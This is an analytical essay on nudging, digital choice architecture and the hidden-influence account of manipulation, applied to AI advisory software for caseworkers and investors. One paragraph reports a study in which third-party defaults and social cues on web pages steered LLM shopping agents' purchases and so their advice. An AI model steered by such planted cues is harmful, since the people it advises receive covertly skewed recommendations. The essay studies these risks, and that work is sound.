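# Nudging and manipulation in AI advice to officers and investors: the Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum account

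## How advice on a screen can steer a decision

An advisory system is software that ranks, recommends, summarises or prompts while a person formally makes the decision. An immigration officer may open a case and find a suggested outcome above the evidence. A private investor may open a trading app and find funds listed in an order somebody else chose. People choose differently depending on what they see first, how much they have to type and what happens if they do nothing, and the system's builder decides all three. Behavioural economists have studied such effects for about half a century, largely under the name of nudging since 2008. Philosophers have asked when such steering becomes manipulation, which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined in 2019 as hidden influence on another person's decision-making.

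### Nudges and choice architecture

The standard example is a cafeteria. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, an early statement of their view, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) imagined a director who discovers that the order of the food affects what customers take. She can arrange it to make the customers best off, at random, or to make them as obese as possible. She cannot avoid influencing their choices, because the food has to go in some order. In a talk also titled *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler (2008) added a director who features whatever earns her the largest bribes from suppliers.

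Choice architecture is the setting in which a person makes a choice, including which options appear, their order, the default and the wording. A nudge is a feature of that setting that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing incentives. *What Is a Nudge?*, an online explainer that quotes the definition from Thaler and Sunstein's book *Nudge*, also includes the condition that the intervention must be "easy and cheap to avoid". Putting fruit at eye level counts as a nudge, but banning junk food does not.

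Nudges extend beyond the cafeteria example. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, counts reminders, warnings and GPS directions as nudges, but excludes taxes, subsidies and fines. Sunstein also denies that nudges as such exploit human biases. A driver with no biases still benefits from a GPS, and the driver chose the destination. Some nudges inform people, while others work because people are not paying attention, so calling something a nudge does little to settle whether it is acceptable.

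The best-known nudge is the pension default, where a default is what happens if a person does nothing. Most American 401(k) plans, which are workplace retirement accounts, used to require new employees to fill in a form to join. Under automatic enrolment, employees join unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein cite a study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea in which this change raised initial enrolment from 49% to 86% without removing any options. Thaler and Sunstein give two explanations. One is inertia, since changing anything takes time and effort and people put it off. The other is that employees treat the default as a recommendation because they assume somebody thought about what suits most people. These employees are drawing an inference about whoever set the default, and its reliability depends on that person's motives.

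Later work found a smaller effect on pension saving. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 people who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as early studies did, gives an average gain in saving of 2.6% of income. Once Choi and colleagues allowed for job changes, withdrawals and the employer contributions that early leavers forfeit, the gain fell to 0.6%, partly because employees outside the automatic schemes caught up by themselves. Pension savers have years to catch up, but an officer who accepts a preselected outcome may never open the file again, so the large first-day effect is probably the better guide for officers.

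### The same thing on a screen

A digital nudge is a nudge that works through the design of a screen, an app or a conversation. In *Digital Nudging*, Weinmann, Schneider and vom Brocke (2016) write about user interfaces and expressly include the workflow screens of office software, so an officer's casework system counts as much as an online shop. One of their examples is the payment app Square, where tips went up after the app preselected a tip and left customers to choose "no tipping". They also point out that designers who never think about nudging still steer users by accident.

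Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria looks the same to everyone in the queue. In *Invisible Influence*, Susser asks what would follow if the director could rearrange it for each customer. This would be hard in a real cafeteria but is routine in software, where an app can vary the options, their wording and when they appear according to what its operator knows about the user.

Advice can also steer a decision indirectly, when the AI giving it has itself been nudged. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, sent 3,600 AI shopping agents, programs that browse and buy for a user, through a simulated grocery store. Defaults and social cues both shifted what the agents bought. More extensive reasoning weakened the effect of defaults but strengthened the effect of social cues. A nudge that a third party put on a web page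 may therefore affect the recommendation such an agent gives an investor.

### Eight ways to steer without removing an option

The strongest investor example of a default is the default fund in Sweden's state premium pension system, which Thaler describes in his Nobel lecture, *The Evolution of Behavioral Economics* (2017). The fund's managers added 25% leverage in 2010 and raised it to 50% in 2011, so that a 10% fall in the market would cost savers 15%. Thaler calculated that the fund would have lost 82% with that much leverage in 2006–8. Savers could move to an almost identical fund without leverage. Thaler found no sign that the three million people in the default fund had noticed.

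The order of a list affects what people choose even when looking further down takes almost no effort. Sunstein's example is television channels, where viewers are more likely to pick number 2 or 3 than number 150 or 200. Suppose a trading app orders its funds by the commission each one pays and heads the list "Top picks". Users can still choose any fund, but the app, like the bribed cafeteria director, has arranged the options for its own profit.

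Framing presents the same fact in a different way. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) cite a 1982 finding that patients agree to a treatment far more readily if they hear its survival rate than if they hear its mortality rate. Similarly, a casework screen could show an officer that 5% of similar applicants overstayed their visas, or that 95% left on time.

Anchoring is the pull of a starting figure on a later judgement. An officer who sees a risk score of 8 out of 10 and then reads the interview will tend to finish closer to 8 than one who reads the interview first. The tool's builder can often easily change the order so that the interview comes before the score.

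Friction is extra effort, such as a required explanation, that comes with one option and not with another. Thaler and Sunstein consider moving a cafeteria's desserts to a separate spot, so that diners have to get up again to fetch one, and defend this as a way to help diners who want to resist dessert. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a similar effect among people reviewing an AI system's suggested labels, who corrected them less often when a correction took additional effort. For an investor, friction might mean that buying takes one swipe but withdrawing takes five screens. If enough steps are added, the influence is no longer easy and cheap to avoid, so it no longer meets the definition of a nudge. In the 2008 talk, Thaler said that opting out should ideally take one click, but conceded that it would sometimes take more.

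Timing matters because people agree to things at one moment that they would refuse at another. Save More Tomorrow, a plan that Thaler designed with Shlomo Benartzi, asks employees to commit now to saving more out of future pay rises, so that their pay never visibly drops. In the first trial, the employees who joined had all turned down advice to save more straight away, yet they went from saving 3.5% of income to 13.6% after four rises. Because they chose to join, some of the increase may reflect who they were. Timing could also be used against an officer, by showing a reminder of the day's case target just as a complicated file opens.

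Social proof means using other people's choices as a guide to one's own. Frey and Ethayarajh cite letters that compared households' electricity use with their neighbours' and cut consumption by about 2% on average. An officer might see on screen that colleagues refused 80% of similar applications. This figure could make decisions more consistent, but it could also become self-reinforcing, since each new refusal raises the figure the next officer sees.

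Omission means leaving something off the screen that a person could still find elsewhere. An app that compares pension funds might leave out a cheap one that the app's owner doesn't sell. This is the hardest of the eight to reconcile with the definition of a nudge, because the investor is still free to buy the missing fund but can't easily avoid the influence without some hint that anything is missing. Susser includes the selection of options and their framing among the things algorithms now determine.

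### Automation bias

These techniques work on paper forms too. Software adds automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alert. An officer who approves a doubtful file because the software did not flag it makes an error of omission. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Automation bias persists with better software and may even increase. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more such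 errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

How common automation bias is depends a good deal on who is deciding and under what conditions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reports a rate of about 7% for automation bias "in its purest form". Time pressure did not make those errors more frequent, though there may have been too few to tell. It did make participants rely more on the advice. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets a target-identification task, then advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, then a chance to reconsider. The cadets were less prone to error than a comparable sample of the public. The researchers suspect that training explains the gap but say they cannot prove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI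 has accumulated since January 2025.

### Choosing for oneself and deciding for others

Investors choose for themselves and bear the results, whereas officers, meaning officials who decide other people's cases under a public duty, exercise the state's power, and other people bear the results. Most of the literature on nudging is about choosers like the investor. The usual test is whether a nudge makes choosers better off by their own judgment, and Sunstein sets aside effects on third parties when he applies it.

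An officer's decision should be judged by whether it is lawful, accurate and fair to the applicant, who never sees the screen. A screen that offers a ready-made refusal may make the officer better off by the officer's own standards, since it can save typing, shorten the queue and let the officer go home earlier, but these benefits don't count in favour of the refusal. Defenders of nudging usually reply to critics that people remain free to ignore a nudge. Here only the officer has that freedom, so it doesn't help the applicant.

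Investors and officers also get different feedback on their decisions. Thaler lists feedback among the principles of good choice architecture because people do not learn without it. Investors can check their balance, though three million Swedes apparently did not, while an officer who wrongly refuses someone may hear nothing more of the case. Officers also decide many cases, so a display that changes two decisions in a hundred would affect twenty different people in a thousand cases.

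The investor's case is difficult too. People are free to take risks with their own money that an officer must not take with an applicant's claim, and a designer who respects that freedom can also profit from it.

### Support or manipulation

Most people accept some steering. Sunstein discusses a survey of 952 Swedes and Americans in which large majorities in both countries approved of rearranging a cafeteria to promote healthy food. Only 42.9% of the Americans approved of registering people as organ donors by default, and only 45.7% approved of adding a climate fee to air fares by default. Sunstein thinks people object when a designer turns their inertia or inattention against them, but he grants that public opinion cannot settle the ethics.

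Sunstein (2015), in *The Ethics of Nudging*, holds that a convincing objection to a nudge is unlikely if its ends are legitimate and it is fully transparent, but he allows that manipulative interventions are another matter. A suggested outcome at the top of a file can save an officer an hour of searching, but it can also make refusal the quickest way to the next case. A prompt to rebalance a portfolio can protect an investor's savings, earn the app's provider a commission, or do both. It remains to explain when such steering supports the person who has to decide and when it manipulates them.

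## The definition of manipulation as hidden influence

By 2019, scholars were calling targeted advertising, gig-work apps and political micro-targeting manipulative without agreeing on what the word meant. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), published in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, proposed a definition. A shorter version for policymakers, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), appeared in Internet Policy Review. The papers differ on what the definition requires besides hidden influence, and that difference matters for software that shows every user the same screen.

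### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

Susser and colleagues begin with the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales team to work longer hours. She could argue that shoppers stay out later in summer, so late shifts would earn the team more commission. If that failed, she could offer overtime pay. Both count as persuasion. The argument changes how the staff understand their options, and the pay changes the options themselves. In both cases, the manager is open about what she is doing and the staff can still refuse.

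She could also threaten to sack anyone who leaves on time, or hold a gun to their heads. This is coercion, which removes every acceptable option except the one the manager wants. Coerced people lose their choice but keep their ability to make decisions. They understand the threat, decide to give in, and can explain afterwards why they did. A few refuse, as some Germans did when the Nazis threatened them with death for protecting Jewish neighbours.

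Now suppose the manager has no authority to sack anyone, or the gun is a convincing fake. The staff know she is influencing them but are mistaken about how, because she has given them a false belief about their options. This is deception, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum treat as one form of manipulation.

Manipulation can also work without any false belief. One of their examples is a domestic argument in which one partner casually mentions something the other still feels guilty about, to wear down their resolve. If a salesman let a colleague down last week, the dealership manager could do the same to him by mentioning the colleague just before asking who can stay late. Everything the manager says may be true, but the tactic depends on the salesman not noticing why she said it.

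### What makes an influence hidden

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum use two stories about martinis to explain why hiddenness matters so much to them. In the first, a man loves martinis but ought not to drink, and his friends parade the finest ones in front of him. He sees what they are doing and gives in. Susser and colleagues say that he has acted on bad reasons, or that his friends have coerced him if he could not resist. They deny that anyone has manipulated him, because he knew about the pressure while he was deciding and could try to resist it.

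In the second story, the man plans an evening of drinking that he agrees is a bad idea. Other friends, who know he worries about his weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. He stays sober and has no idea that they planned it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum call this manipulation even though he made what he considers the better decision. Their account excludes open temptation and blatant guilt trips, which some philosophers hold can also be manipulative.

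Whether someone has been manipulated depends on whether they were aware of the influence, not on whether they acted rationally. People can act irrationally without anyone manipulating them. A manipulated person can also reason well from a lie, like the person in the shorter paper who cleans the house because a partner falsely said their mother was coming to visit.

Under the Georgetown definition, an influence is hidden if it affects people's beliefs, desires, emotions, habits or behaviour without their conscious awareness, or if it stops them from becoming aware of it by undermining "usually reliable assumptions". The shorter paper has a simpler version of the second condition, which is that the targets could not easily discover the influence even if they tried to work out what was affecting them.

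The clause about assumptions answers an objection from Sunstein. He agrees that manipulation is usually hidden but thinks hiddenness is too hard to spell out to serve as a definition. He asks whether governments that require frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also disclose the psychological mechanisms that make the pictures effective, or else count as hiding something.

Susser and colleagues argue that people need not understand everything about an influence for it to count as open. Nobody knows everything that shapes a choice, but people cope because they can take certain things for granted. A smoker who sees a picture warning on a cigarette pack can guess that health officials want people to stop smoking, and that they are using fear and disgust as well as information. That rough understanding is enough to keep the influence from being hidden. But suppose it turned out that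 the alcohol lobby had paid officials to print the warnings, hoping to drive people from smoking to drinking. The influence would then have been hidden, and the public would be right to feel manipulated.

The packet looks the same in both versions and affects the smoker in the same way, but the purpose behind it differs. An advisory system can therefore disclose a good deal about how it works and still hide the purpose of its advice. Suppose an officer assumes that a suggested refusal reflects the applicant's file, when the agency has tuned the suggestions to meet a quota. A label saying that software generated the suggestion would not correct that assumption.

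It is less clear which assumptions count as reliable. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum say that people "ought to be able to assume" that nobody is secretly staging their lives, as happens to the hero of the film The Truman Show. The test is therefore partly what people are entitled to expect. If it were only what people do expect, a company could escape the charge of manipulation by becoming so notorious that its customers expected nothing better. Their account has no general method for deciding what people are entitled to expect, although an adviser's legal duties or an officer's job description would often help.

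Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also require that the manipulator intends the influence to be hidden. People know that much of what affects them escapes their notice, but they do not expect somebody to meddle with their decisions on purpose. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, also excludes the effects of cold weather and snow, but requires only an intention to influence. A design team might put a suggested outcome above the evidence to save officers some scrolling, without intending to hide its influence. Even if the layout swayed thousands of decisions, the team would not have manipulated anyone on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, though it might have been careless. Their requirement also raises the question of whether an AI system can intend to hide anything.

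### Manipulative practices and their three marks

Susser and colleagues call manipulation a "success concept", meaning that it occurs only if the hidden influence affects the target's decision-making. They liken it to deception, which requires the listener to come to believe something false, whereas lying depends only on what the speaker did.

Manipulation does not have to change the final decision. An investor might have bought the same fund without the app's hidden influence, but that influence was still part of how the investor decided. Manipulation is therefore very hard to prove in a particular case, because the evidence has to cover both the manipulator's intentions and the target's thinking.

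Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum mostly judge manipulative practices, which they define as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A practice can be manipulative even if it fails on a given occasion. An auditor can therefore start with the system's design and its builder's aims, without first reconstructing what a particular officer was thinking.

Manipulative practices are hidden and targeted, and they exploit decision-making vulnerabilities. A decision-making vulnerability is a bias, emotion, need or circumstance that someone can use to steer another person's choice. Most people share some of these, such as anchoring bias. Others come from a person's place in society, such as poverty, or from individual history and habits. These vulnerabilities can also compound one another. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum point out that many American communities of colour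 are under closer surveillance than white ones, which gives would-be manipulators more information about residents' individual weaknesses.

In the Georgetown paper, the only necessary condition for manipulation is that the influence is hidden. Manipulators impose this influence by targeting people and exploiting their vulnerabilities, and closer targeting makes a practice more worrying. In the shorter paper, Susser and colleagues include both in the definition, so manipulating people means covertly influencing them by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities.

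An advisory system can count as manipulative under one version but not the other. An agency normally gives all its officers the same screen. If it deliberately hid the purpose of a preselected refusal, the Georgetown definition would cover the case even if the agency had not tailored the screen to particular officers. The shorter definition covers it only if "targeting" can mean aiming at a weakness that nearly everyone has. The Georgetown version fits workplace software better, because an influence can be just as hidden from a whole office as from one officer.

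### Which nudges are manipulative

Both papers judge a nudge by whether it is hidden and whether it exploits vulnerabilities. Nutrition labels do neither, since shoppers know why the labels are there and the information helps them think about what they are buying. Susser and colleagues think most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein recommend are similarly transparent and correct people's weaknesses instead of exploiting them.

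The cafeteria example is harder to classify. In the shorter paper, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum call placing healthy food at eye level "plausibly manipulative" because it uses a bias and is meant to work outside diners' awareness. In the Georgetown paper, they use the cafeteria to show how most nudges differ from manipulation, since the food placement is the same for everyone. Each verdict would fit better with the definition in the other paper.

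In their remaining example, the state of Minnesota told residents that 90% of Minnesotans pay their taxes, hoping the rest would pay too. Susser and colleagues consider this plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed it, because its purpose may have been hidden even though the statement was true. This seems harsh by the standard they apply to cigarette packets, since someone who reads in a letter from the tax office that most people pay their taxes can probably guess the letter's purpose.

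In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Truthful information about what most people do is generally not manipulative by this test, because people can think about it, so he would probably accept the Minnesota message. He does see mild manipulation in a health warning that says a risk will triple when it will rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, though he thinks it is perhaps justified if it saves lives. On the hidden-influence account, the judgment would depend on whether the audience could safely assume that officials would mention how small the risk was.

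Susser and colleagues object that "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition is a value judgment, which causes a problem when manipulation is justified. Sunstein accepts that the police may manipulate a kidnapper to save a victim. Susser and colleagues argue that if the police were right to do so, they must have engaged the kidnapper's reasoning as much as they should have, and so by Sunstein's definition they did not manipulate him. But Sunstein had already answered this objection in a footnote about kidnappers in his 2015 draft, where he explains that "sufficiently" refers to how much reflection takes place, not to whether the influence is justified. He still does not say how much reflection is enough, and he acknowledges that the word leaves some ambiguity.

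His own verdicts also depend partly on hiddenness. He argues that a default rule is not manipulative as long as the official who sets it "is not hiding or suppressing anything". Without that condition, his test might count defaults that work through inertia as manipulative, since inertia involves no reflection.

Sunstein has since revised his wording but has not adopted the rival definition. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, he still lists graphic cigarette warnings among the cases a definition has to sort out, and he doubts that any single definition will cover everything. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes manipulation as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Covert influence is one common way of failing to respect that capacity, and the book's *Epilogue* (2025) associates it with some of the worst cases. The two sides agree that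 hidden influence is often manipulative, but they disagree about open influences that leave people little room to think. Sunstein's new term, "respect", also requires at least as much of a value judgment as his earlier "sufficiently" did.

### Facebook, Cambridge Analytica and Uber

Susser and colleagues apply the three marks to practices that journalists and researchers had already criticised. In May 2017 an Australian newspaper, citing a leaked Facebook strategy document, reported that the company could tell from posts, pictures and online activity when teenagers as young as fourteen felt "worthless" or "insecure", and that advertisers could use this to time their advertisements. Facebook called the report misleading and said it did not target advertisements in this way.

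Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum consider the reported practice manipulative "beyond any doubt". It would single out individuals and deliberately exploit their low moods, and few teenagers would know why a particular advertisement had appeared at that moment. The only uncertainty is whether Facebook did it.

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data through a personality quiz on Facebook. A few hundred thousand people took the quiz, but Facebook at the time also let app developers collect data about users' friends, so the firm may have obtained data from as many as 87 million accounts. It claimed to have profiled about 220 million American voters. Christopher Wylie, a whistleblower who had worked there, said that the firm set out to exploit what it knew about people and "target their inner demons".

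Susser and colleagues conclude that Cambridge Analytica used manipulative practices, because voters had little reason to suspect that anyone had fitted the advertisements to their personalities. They say nobody knows how well these methods worked, so they do not claim that the firm manipulated the electorate.

This verdict still depends somewhat on whether the methods could work, since a practice is manipulative if a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation. Much of the evidence about Cambridge Analytica's powers comes from the firm's own sales talk. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also cite an experiment by Sandra Matz and colleagues, who reported that matching advertisements to people's psychological profiles changed how often those people clicked and bought. That makes the expectation reasonable, but it does not support Susser et al.'s remark that it "seems incontrovertible"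 that the firm's efforts worked at some level.

Uber is the most useful of the three for thinking about advisory systems, because its app advised drivers who formally decided for themselves when and where to work. The company treated drivers as independent contractors, so it could not order them to a busy district. Uber also wanted plenty of cars on the road and low fares, whereas drivers earned more per trip when cars were scarce and prices surged.

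One of Uber's tools was a heat map that coloured districts by demand. Susser, drawing on work by Ryan Calo and Alex Rosenblat, explains that the map at first showed the exact surge premium alongside the colours, but Uber removed the figures in October 2015. Drivers who had learned to follow the map therefore continued to do so without knowing what they would earn on arrival. The map also mixed current demand with predicted demand. Susser and colleagues judge it clearly manipulative because Uber intentionally misled drivers about what it showed.

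Susser and colleagues are more lenient about automatic queuing, in which the app lined up a driver's next ride before the current one ended. Drivers could turn this off, but it was on by default and came back on after breaks. It exploited the fact that people need time to decide whether to stop working. But drivers could see what was happening. Susser and colleagues suspect that drivers felt pressured but not tricked, and conclude that queuing is not obviously manipulative, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

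Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reach a similar conclusion about the messages Uber showed drivers who tried to log off, such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" The target was arbitrary, and the message exploited people's wish to reach a goal once it is close. Susser et al. nevertheless find the message neither hidden nor significantly targeted, and so not manipulative. They would worry if Uber secretly set the targets to match drivers' bills and sent the message when a driver was desperate for money.

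The verdicts on queuing and on the log-off messages depend on what drivers probably understood, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum offer no survey of drivers to support them. A driver can read a message without realising that the company picked the figure because it was just out of reach. Drivers who knew that Uber wanted them to stay on the road had the kind of rough understanding that smokers have of cigarette warnings, while drivers who took the message for a neutral earnings report did not. A survey could therefore overturn the verdict.

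Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe another Uber practice without saying whether it is manipulative. Staff wrote to drivers under female names because research suggested that the mostly male drivers would respond better. By the authors' own test, this looks worse than the log-off messages. Drivers would normally assume the sender's name was real, and Uber exploited that assumption along with what it knew about the group.

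### Choice architecture that adapts to the user

Susser uses the term "adaptive choice architecture" for software that adjusts to each user, as if a cafeteria were rearranged for each customer. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls the resulting influences "hypernudges". Unlike an ordinary nudge, a hypernudge can change each time a person opens the app, without anyone redesigning it.

The operator collects data on what people do, infers what is likely to influence them, and adjusts the wording, order or timing of what they see. It then records how they respond and adjusts again. One common method is A/B testing, in which the operator shows different groups of users different versions of a screen to find out which works better. Some nudges are meant to get people to reveal more about themselves, which provides data for the next round.

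The operator can also compare one user with millions of others and find tendencies that the user has never noticed. An investor who always buys after two days of rising prices may be unaware of the habit, but the operator could easily find it in the app's records. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow wrote that manipulators seldom know other people's weaknesses well enough to exploit them, and so usually have to resort to deception. Susser and colleagues argue that technology has removed this obstacle.

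A fitness app shows how hidden influence can work inside advice. In a study that Susser discusses, Marijn Sax and colleagues looked at Garmin Connect, which uses data from a wearable tracker. When someone took fewer steps than usual, the app showed a graph of the drop next to a list of ten healthy work habits. One of the ten was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme, presented as ordinary advice. People who use a health app can normally assume that its tips are there for their health, and the advertisement took advantage of that assumption.

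Personalisation can also be harmless. A doctor's contact details on a health website reach people already looking for something similar, and Susser and colleagues think this advertisement is unlikely to influence anyone covertly. But they would condemn a psychiatrist's advertisement shown only to people thought to be depressed, at the times of day when those people were thought to feel worst. Both advertisements are tailored to their audience, but the second targets people by a vulnerability and gives them no sign that it does.

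Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum add that people tend to stop noticing familiar technology. People look through a phone to the message or the map, much as they look through a pair of glasses, and stop asking why the screen is arranged as it is. An officer who has used the same casework system for three years has probably stopped noticing where the suggested outcome appears. This makes influence easier to hide, so software is a convenient means of manipulation. But people stop noticing every well-designed tool, so their inattention is not evidence that anyone meant to hide an influence or that a particular program manipulates.

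### The harm to autonomy

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms personal autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices. Autonomy requires competency, the ability to think through options, form an intention and act on it. It also requires authenticity, which means that people would, on reflection, endorse their values and reasons for acting as their own. For both, it is enough that people could roughly explain their reasons if asked, and they don't need to examine themselves constantly.

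Hidden influence can damage both competency and authenticity. An investor might buy the first fund on a "Top picks" list, mistaking a ranking by commission for impartial advice. The investor cannot take the commission into account, so competency suffers. Asked about the purchase, the investor would say that the fund looked like the best one available. On learning why it came first, the investor might no longer stand by the decision, which is a failure of authenticity.

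People who cannot look after their own interests will often lose money as well. Calo thinks influence becomes alarming when the two parties' interests diverge. For Susser and colleagues, the financial loss is real but results from the deeper harm to autonomy, so a refund would not fully remedy the harm.

It also follows that well-meant manipulation does harm. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum imagine a manipulator who subtly gets someone to eat better, exercise and work hard. The person is healthier and perhaps richer, but no longer understands their own behaviour. Someone whose lifelong bad habit vanished overnight would be pleased, but probably also confused and suspicious. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures even if a decorator or a talented graduate student would do it better. Scanlon's examples are all about his own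 life, so they support the investor's claim to decide more directly than the officer's, since an asylum refusal is a decision about someone else's life and doesn't need to express the officer's taste.

Sunstein considers the same problem from the standpoint of welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. He imagines a manipulator who is kind, knows everything relevant and never makes a mistake, and concludes that a welfarist should celebrate this manipulator, apart from any distress people feel if they find out. He adds that real manipulators are unlikely to be so kind or well informed. Susser and colleagues would see a loss even if nobody found out, because the manipulated person did not fully make the decision.

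Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation, though harmful, is not always wrong and might be justified if it were the only way to save someone's life. They expect such cases to be rare and worry more about hidden influence becoming a routine part of daily life. They also note that people tolerate more interference in some settings than in others, and that American rules are looser for commercial advertising than for elections. Similarly, they argue that putting the fruit at eye level in the cafeteria may be manipulative but still justified if the benefit is large enough.

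## Objections: open manipulation, careless influence and autonomy

Many people would call nagging manipulation, along with guilt trips and peer pressure, even though people who give in to nagging usually know they are being nagged. The philosopher Robert Noggle, who has a rival definition, raises these cases against the hidden-influence account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry he revised in March 2026. If he is right, an agency could manipulate its officers through an advisory system while telling them exactly what it was doing, and better labels would not prevent this.

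### Guilt trips, temptation and a recovering alcoholic

The ethicist Michael Klenk (2021) quotes two well-known examples in *(Online) manipulation*. In one, by Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike considers too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing this will make her feel guilty. She cancels, though she can see clearly what he is doing.

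In Moti Gorin's example, a recovering alcoholic is competing with a colleague for a promotion. He drinks in front of her, offers her alcohol and describes the pleasures of being drunk, making no secret of his aim. After a stressful event she takes a drink, then more, misses work and loses the promotion. Noggle's own example, from 1996, is Satan tempting Christ during his fast in the wilderness.

Susser and colleagues reply that all three cases resemble their first martini story, in which the temptation is open, so the target either faced coercion or acted on bad reasons. They add that an inner struggle is the clearest sign that the choice was the target's own.

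Coercion and bad reasons do not cover every case. Coercion removes every acceptable alternative, but Janice could still have gone to New York. Nobody threatened the recovering alcoholic. A craving too strong to resist would also damage her ability to make decisions, and coercion leaves that ability intact.

Bad reasons don't fit these cases much better. Her parents' fear gave Janice some reason to stay at home, even if she gave it too much weight. The alcoholic may never have thought her rival had given her a reason to drink. She may have decided to refuse and then drunk anyway, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. Susser and colleagues discuss weakness of will but conclude only that the drinker made the choice. This is true, but it doesn't settle whether somebody else deliberately used her weakness.

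People can also act on good reasons that an opponent has manufactured. Klenk borrows a wartime case from Krstić and Saville, in which Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to African American soldiers who deserted. The propagandists expected these soldiers to see through the promise, but hoped that white soldiers would worry that it would work. Distrust spread, and the Americans withdrew the black units. Nobody had coerced the Americans, and the distrust, once real, gave them a reason to withdraw the units.

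A defender could answer that the propagandists manipulated a situation and not a person. But Susser and colleagues themselves reject a sharp line between the two, since manipulators often change people's situations to interfere with their decisions.

Another defence is that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry attributes this view to Radim Belohrad, and a weaker version to Gregory Whitfield, who requires only that manipulators can plausibly deny their intentions. This defence fits the cigarette warnings, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the parents know what the teenager wants.

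The critics are therefore probably right about how people use the word "manipulation". Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum can still condemn open pressure under another name, as they allowed in the case of Uber's automatic queuing. But they would need another explanation of why such pressure is wrong, because their theory of manipulation cannot provide one.

### When the target notices

Klenk has another argument, which does not depend on anyone's reaction to examples. He imagines a car salesman who tries to sell a more expensive model by asking the buyer to picture colleagues' envy. If the buyer sees through this, the influence isn't hidden, so on the hidden-influence account there was no manipulation. Klenk objects that whether the salesman acted manipulatively should not depend on the buyer's alertness or on luck.

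He also thinks the account shifts responsibility to the victim. If people can prevent manipulation by noticing it, they may seem to have a duty to notice it. Governments may then find it easier to educate the public than to restrain companies. Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) repeats this warning for generative AI.

Klenk works mainly from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's shorter paper, but their Georgetown paper already answers the case of the salesman. In that paper's terms, the salesman's technique can be a manipulative practice even if this buyer doesn't fall for it. The argument about responsibility is even weaker. A householder who wakes up and bolts the door can prevent a burglary, but people who sleep through one are not to blame for it.

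A harder question in the 2025 paper is what has to be hidden. If it is the source of a message, any undeclared AI-written message that influences someone is manipulative, even an accurate reminder of a deadline. The clause about reliable assumptions avoids this result, since readers rely on the date being right and seldom care who wrote the reminder. The clause is less helpful for advice, because some people care a great deal about who is advising them and others only want the answer.

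### Manipulation as a mistake

In his 1996 theory, Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that each have an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things people have reason to want, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Manipulators try to move one of these away from its ideal.

Noggle's 1996 test uses the manipulator's own ideals. Mike sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel guilty, so by this test he isn't manipulating her. Barnhill uses objective ideals and adds that the target must fall short of them in ways that are typically, or in the circumstances probably, against the target's interests. Her version avoids an awkward consequence of Noggle's, under which builders could frighten officers without manipulating them if the builders sincerely believed that officers should be afraid of every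 applicant.

Susser and colleagues object that manipulators can also move people towards an ideal, as the friends in the second martini story did by posting articles about calories. By Noggle's 1996 test, those friends probably did not manipulate anyone.

Noggle's levers explain trickery better than pressure. A father who buys a phone to stop the nagging need not have acquired any false belief or misplaced emotion. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle argues that such pressure works only if the target acts from weakness of will. Giving in against one's better judgment and adopting a false belief are both mistakes, so he can define manipulation as the attempt to get someone to make a mistake. He defended this "Mistake Account" in a 2025 book and discusses its four main elements in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026).

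The new theory fits the recovering alcoholic very well, but it fits emotional blackmail less well. Suppose a man threatens to end a friendship unless his friend lends him money, and she decides she values the friendship more than the money. She acts on her considered judgment, so she isn't weak-willed, yet many people would say he manipulated her. Noggle could reply that she overvalued the friendship, but that won't be true in every such case. He acknowledges in his encyclopedia entry that the claim about weakness of will may not convince everyone.

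### Manipulation as careless influence

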